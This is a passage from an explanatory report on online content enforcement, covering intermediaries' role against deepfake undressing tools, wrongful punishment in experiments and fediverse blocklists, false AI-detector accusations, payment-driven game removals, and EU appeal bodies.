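The third way is to put pressure on intermediaries. In 2025, 47 American state attorneys general wrote to payment companies and search engines, asking them to stop helping people find and pay for deepfake tools. The letters carried no penalty, but a company that has received one can't easily claim ignorance later. When the EU's ban on undressing tools took effect, the Commission formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. Those companies have offices and money in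 Europe, so the Commission can put far more pressure on them than on an anonymous developer abroad.

In Britain, Ofcom can go further and ask a court for business disruption measures. One kind of order requires payment, advertising or search companies to stop serving a site, and another requires internet providers or app stores to block access to it. Without an order, these companies can choose whether to act. Griffiths explains that getting one is slow because Ofcom usually has to show that the site is still breaking its duties, and even an urgent interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. Ofcom can't get an order just because a site hasn't paid a fine.

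Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom apply for an order when it has reasonable grounds for suspicion and the risk is serious, and letting one order cover copies of a site at new addresses. Both would help with sites that reappear under other names. He also wants orders against companies that haven't paid. The threat of such an order would put pressure on a site that still earns money in Britain, but not on one that has already blocked British users and doesn't plan to return.

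Byrne objects that such powers amount to censorship and that people can get around a block with a VPN, software that hides which country they are in. Determined users can do this, but a VPN is less useful against payment restrictions, because a British customer still needs a card that the site can accept.

### A few companies hold most of the power

Intermediaries are separate from the state, but their power is concentrated in a few companies, so they are not the decentralised alternative to regulation that people sometimes describe. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 undressing sites, which found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let visitors sign in through Google. Two companies run the main app stores, and a handful of card networks handle most online card payments outside China.

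This concentration makes enforcement effective. Isolating a Fediverse server takes hundreds of separate decisions by administrators, while one decision at Cloudflare could disrupt dozens of undressing sites the same day. But if the company decides not to act, nobody else can easily step in. Advocates criticised Apple and Google for keeping X and Grok in their app stores during the scandal in January 2026, and there was no third store of similar size. App stores can remove a small undressing app with no lawyers much more easily than one of the world's largest social networks.

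Most of these companies are also American, so what they do abroad depends partly on US politics. Vergnolle describes the US administration putting intense pressure on the EU to enforce its platform law less strictly. Bills before both houses of Congress would let Americans sue foreign regulators in US courts, which could make officials in London or Brussels more cautious about ordering an American payment company to stop serving a customer.

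## Who is punished wrongly, and can they appeal?

A blocklist entry, a ban or the loss of card payments can harm someone who did nothing wrong. This happened on a small scale in Fehr and Gächter's experiments in Zurich, where players sometimes paid to punish generous members of their group. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found that players in some cities did this so often that the option to punish did not increase cooperation.

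### An experiment in 16 cities

In this study, 1,120 students played much the same game as in Zurich, in which each player could put up to 20 tokens a round into a shared project. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
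|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no clear difference in the other five. Players punished free riders to a roughly similar degree everywhere, but the cities differed much more in how often players punished someone who had given at least as much as they had. Where this was common, free riders who were punished barely increased their contributions, perhaps because giving more wouldn't have protected them from punishment.

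Revenge seems to be one motive for punishing cooperators. Players who had just lost tokens to punishment tended to punish more cooperators in the next round. But the measure also includes some less perverse behaviour. If a player who gave three tokens out of 20 punished one who gave five, that counted as punishing a cooperator, even though five is a small contribution.

Wrongful punishment can weaken a rule online in the same way. In the earlier formula, the threat of permanent expulsion deterred gains up to 45 when δ = 0.9, b = 10 and p = 0.5. That assumed that members who kept the rules were safe. Suppose instead that they have a chance q of wrongful expulsion every month. The condition becomes

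g ≤ (p − q)δb/(1 − δ(1 − q))

The largest gain the threat can deter falls from 45 to 37 when q is 2%, and to 19 when q is 10%. Keeping the rules protects people less, and membership is worth less because it may end even if they comply.

Players punished cooperators more in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that informal sanctions may work best alongside effective courts, not as a replacement for them. A comparison of sixteen groups of students can't establish causation, but the pattern gives some reason to doubt that volunteers can simply take over where the state is absent.

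### The Bad Space dispute

A bitter dispute broke out in September 2023 over The Bad Space, the blocklist with "heat ratings". The Nexus of Privacy's *It's possible to talk about The Bad Space without being racist* gives a detailed account, though its author sympathises with the project. The list's developer, Ro, is Black and had helped run Play Vicious, a server that faced severe harassment until it shut down in 2020.

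In mid-September a bug added dozens of servers to the list. They included tech.lgbt, a server for LGBTQ+ people interested in technology, and a server run by trans women. The site didn't show whether its sources had cut off a server or only silenced it, and it had no obvious appeals process.

Nobody was using The Bad Space as a blocklist at the time, according to The Nexus of Privacy, so the bug itself probably cut few connections. The argument about it did more damage. Some people took the entries as proof that the list was anti-trans. People who had harassed Ro for years joined in, and somebody attacked the site with a flood of traffic. Servers then defederated from one another over how their moderators had behaved. In an October retrospective, Tech.LGBT (2023) acknowledged that a post written in "unfettered panic" had unintentionally lent credibility to the harassment.

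Ro fixed the bug about a week after it became known. One entry also reflected a questionable human decision by a source, which had limited the trans women's server over its branding. Another administrator contacted the source and settled the matter, and The Bad Space stopped using that source. It is harder to tell whether the list as a whole was biased. Nobody has a census of who runs fediverse servers, so nobody can say whether trans-run servers were overrepresented on it.

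### Accused of using AI

In 2023 a student at the University of California, Davis, received a failing grade on a history exam after his professor ran his answers through GPTZero, an AI detector. USA Today reported that the university later cleared him. In December 2022, volunteer moderators of r/Art, a Reddit forum with more than 20 million members, banned the artist Ben Moran for posting a picture they thought was AI-made. He offered to send his working files. According to the exchange he published, a moderator replied that the picture looked so much like AI that it didn't matter whether he had painted it.

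A detector can be right about most texts and still be wrong about half of the people it flags. Suppose that AI wrote 5% of 1,000 posts, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the human posts. It catches 45 of the 50 AI posts. It also flags about 48 of the 950 human posts, so slightly more than half of the accusations are false. In general, if a share r of posts is AI-written, and the detector catches a share c of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of accusations that are correct is

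rc/(rc + f(1 − r))

| Posts written by AI | Human posts wrongly flagged | True accusations | False accusations | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| 40% | 5% | 360 | 30 | 92% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 45 | 5 | 90% |

The first two rows use the estimates that Gilbert cites for Reddit and LinkedIn. The same detector's accusations are much more likely to be correct on a site full of AI text, so a moderator can't judge an accusation from the detector's accuracy alone.

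Even with the better detector in the last row, someone who publishes 100 posts a year would have a 39% chance of at least one false accusation if mistakes were random. In practice, detectors wrongly flag some writers more often than others. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but they were right about most essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have improved a good deal since then, but a moderator still needs a different kind of evidence before punishing anyone, because a second detector may repeat the first one's mistake. On Wikipedia, for example, a moderator can ask an editor for the passage that supports a claim.

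### The games that Steam and itch.io removed

In July 2025 Valve, which runs Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, stopped selling many adult games. It said its payment processors had warned it about breaches of card companies' and banks' rules, and that losing those processors would have stopped customers from buying any games. About a week later itch.io, a smaller shop popular with independent developers, hid all of its adult works from search and browsing. Its founder said the site had to act too quickly to warn creators first.

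The Australian campaign group Collective Shout had asked payment companies to act against games that depicted rape and incest. Many people would support removing those games, and a private shop can choose what it sells. But itch.io's measure also covered lawful adult works unrelated to the complaint.

Developers who wanted to object couldn't tell whom to ask. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had dealt with the processors and banks, not Valve, and that the processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand. At the end of July, itch.io began listing free adult works again, while paid ones had to wait.

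### Notice, reasons, independence and a way back

A review can correct a mistake only if the person knows about the penalty and the reason for it, and someone other than the original decision-maker looks at the case. If the appeal succeeds, the person also needs a way to recover what the penalty took away.

| Who imposes the penalty | Notice | Reasons | Independent reviewer | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
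| A fediverse server | Often none | Sometimes published | None | Ask the administrator, then rebuild lost follower links |
| A shared blocklist | Usually only for those who look | Varies by list | Rarely | A removal request |
| Wikipedia editors who remove AI text | Public edit history | Usually given | Other editors | Restore the text after checking its sources |
| Clients who rate AI agents on a blockchain | Public | Rarely any evidence | None | The reviewer withdraws the rating |
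| A payment company | To the shop, if to anyone | Often vague | None | Find another processor |
| A large social network in the EU | Required | Required | A certified dispute body | Only if the network complies |

Among volunteer-run communities, Wikipedia handles wrongful punishments best because its editors work in public and can undo almost anything. The fediverse does worse, especially on small servers. Zhang and colleagues found that 45.3% of servers with at least 1,000 active users published their blocklists, compared with 13.9% of servers with 10 to 24.

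### Getting off a blocklist

An administrator can appeal against an entry on the CARIAD list by emailing IFTAS in English from an address at the blocked domain, with evidence that the problem has been resolved. IFTAS charges nothing and typically handles requests within three business days. IFTAS's *Abandoned and Unmanaged Domain (AUD) Denylist* has similar terms, except that the request must come from an email address the server lists publicly.

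This suits a server that has cleaned up its spam but is awkward for one that IFTAS listed by mistake, since its administrator has no problem to resolve. IFTAS also hears appeals against its own lists, so nobody independent reviews them.

The Bad Space has since adopted an appeals form. Gehl reports that the group behind the list interviews the server's administrator and then votes. Oliphant, who runs another list, tells administrators to make amends with the servers that blocked them. If eight of his ten sources block a server, its administrator can move it to a less severe tier by persuading one of them to lift the block. Oliphant told Gehl that people rarely try this and often repeat the behaviour that got them listed. But an administrator who did nothing wrong also has good reason not to apologise.

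Better records would make appeals easier. Moderators interviewed by Zhang and colleagues wanted a "receipt" for each block, with its date, its source and notes on the reason. One already writes comments so that each decision is "justifiable, renewable, and reviewable". Mastodon's block records already include a date, a public comment and a private comment, according to its *Admin DomainBlock* documentation.

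Mastodon's record of a server block has no expiry date, although its blocks on individual internet addresses can have one. An expiry date could make a server block lapse after a year, for example, unless somebody renewed it. In late 2023, The Bad Space listed about 650 servers at the 50% heat rating. Reviewing each one yearly would mean about 12 reviews a week, or two hours' work at ten minutes each. That is a lot for a volunteer, and a server devoted to harassment could reconnect if the volunteer fell behind. A sensible compromise would be to let blocks for spam or poor moderation expire, but keep those for child abuse material until somebody lifts them.

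Corrections also have to reach the servers that imported the mistake. In July 2026 IFTAS announced that the web service supplying CARIAD was broken and told administrators to switch to new files. A server that still uses the old address may never receive the correction when IFTAS clears somebody.

### The EU's dispute bodies

The EU has a much more formal system for appeals against private moderation, which matters because platforms mostly enforce their own rules. Agence Europe reports that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their terms of service rather than responding to reports of illegal content.

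Users can complain to the platform itself. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that in two years users contested 165 million decisions this way and platforms reversed about 30%. A user can also go to a certified dispute body without complaining to the platform first. The platform pays for the procedure and must engage in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the decision.

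Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, handles disputes about six large social networks. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and took 65 days on average to reach a decision.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The user won by default because the platform didn't provide the content | 7,378 | 72% |
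| The centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| The centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. This isn't the rate at which platforms punish people wrongly, because users with strong cases are more likely to appeal and most of the reviewed cases were complaints that a platform had left harmful content up. The centre sided with 52% of users whose own content a platform had removed. It sided with 35% of users whose accounts had been suspended, but it could review fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases because the platforms rarely sent the content.

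Winning an appeal often doesn't change the outcome. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a German dispute body. The final outcome matched User Rights' decision in about 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. Two of the paper's authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in getting platforms to cooperate.

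The system is also unavailable to most of the people in this section. The law exempts most platforms that are small businesses, so it would rarely help someone whom a volunteer has banned from a small server. It doesn't cover card companies either.

### How much error is acceptable?

Careful review takes time, and the delay harms victims. A fake nude of a real woman should not stay online for 65 days while a panel considers it. A host can hide the image first and let the uploader appeal afterwards.

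Suppose that leaving a real victim's image up during the review does ten times as much harm as hiding a harmless image for the same period. If P is the chance that the complaint is correct, hiding the image does less harm on average when

10P > 1 − P

Holding a post for a day is justified whenever P, the probability that the accused is guilty, is above 1/11, or about 9%. A permanent ban needs stronger evidence. If banning an innocent person does as much harm as sparing a guilty one, P has to be above 50%. The detector that was right in 49% of its accusations could therefore justify holding a post while a moderator asks about it, but not banning the author.

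Exclusion from one server is much milder than a fine or a prison sentence. The person loses followers and perhaps friends, but can join one of thousands of other servers the same day. Volunteers couldn't moderate if every block required something like a trial.

That argument fails when a person faces the same decision wherever they go. Jaz-Michael King of IFTAS told Gehl that anyone who dislikes its lists shouldn't use them, and that IFTAS has far less influence than people fear. Some evidence supports him. When IFTAS wrote its policy for CARIAD, more than half of the observed services agreed on fewer than 10% of the blocks, so administrators were still making different choices. But administrators choose whether to import a list, and the servers they block have no say. If most of the network subscribed to one list, a mistaken entry would cut a community off from nearly everyone.

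A writer whose style sets off a popular detector has a similar problem if universities, publishers and forums all rely on it. The game developers had it worst, because a game dropped by Steam could normally have been sold on itch.io, but both shops depended on payment companies' approval and gave in to pressure from them within about a week of each other. A company with that much control over a lawful business should have to give notice and reasons, and allow an outside appeal, before it cuts the business off.
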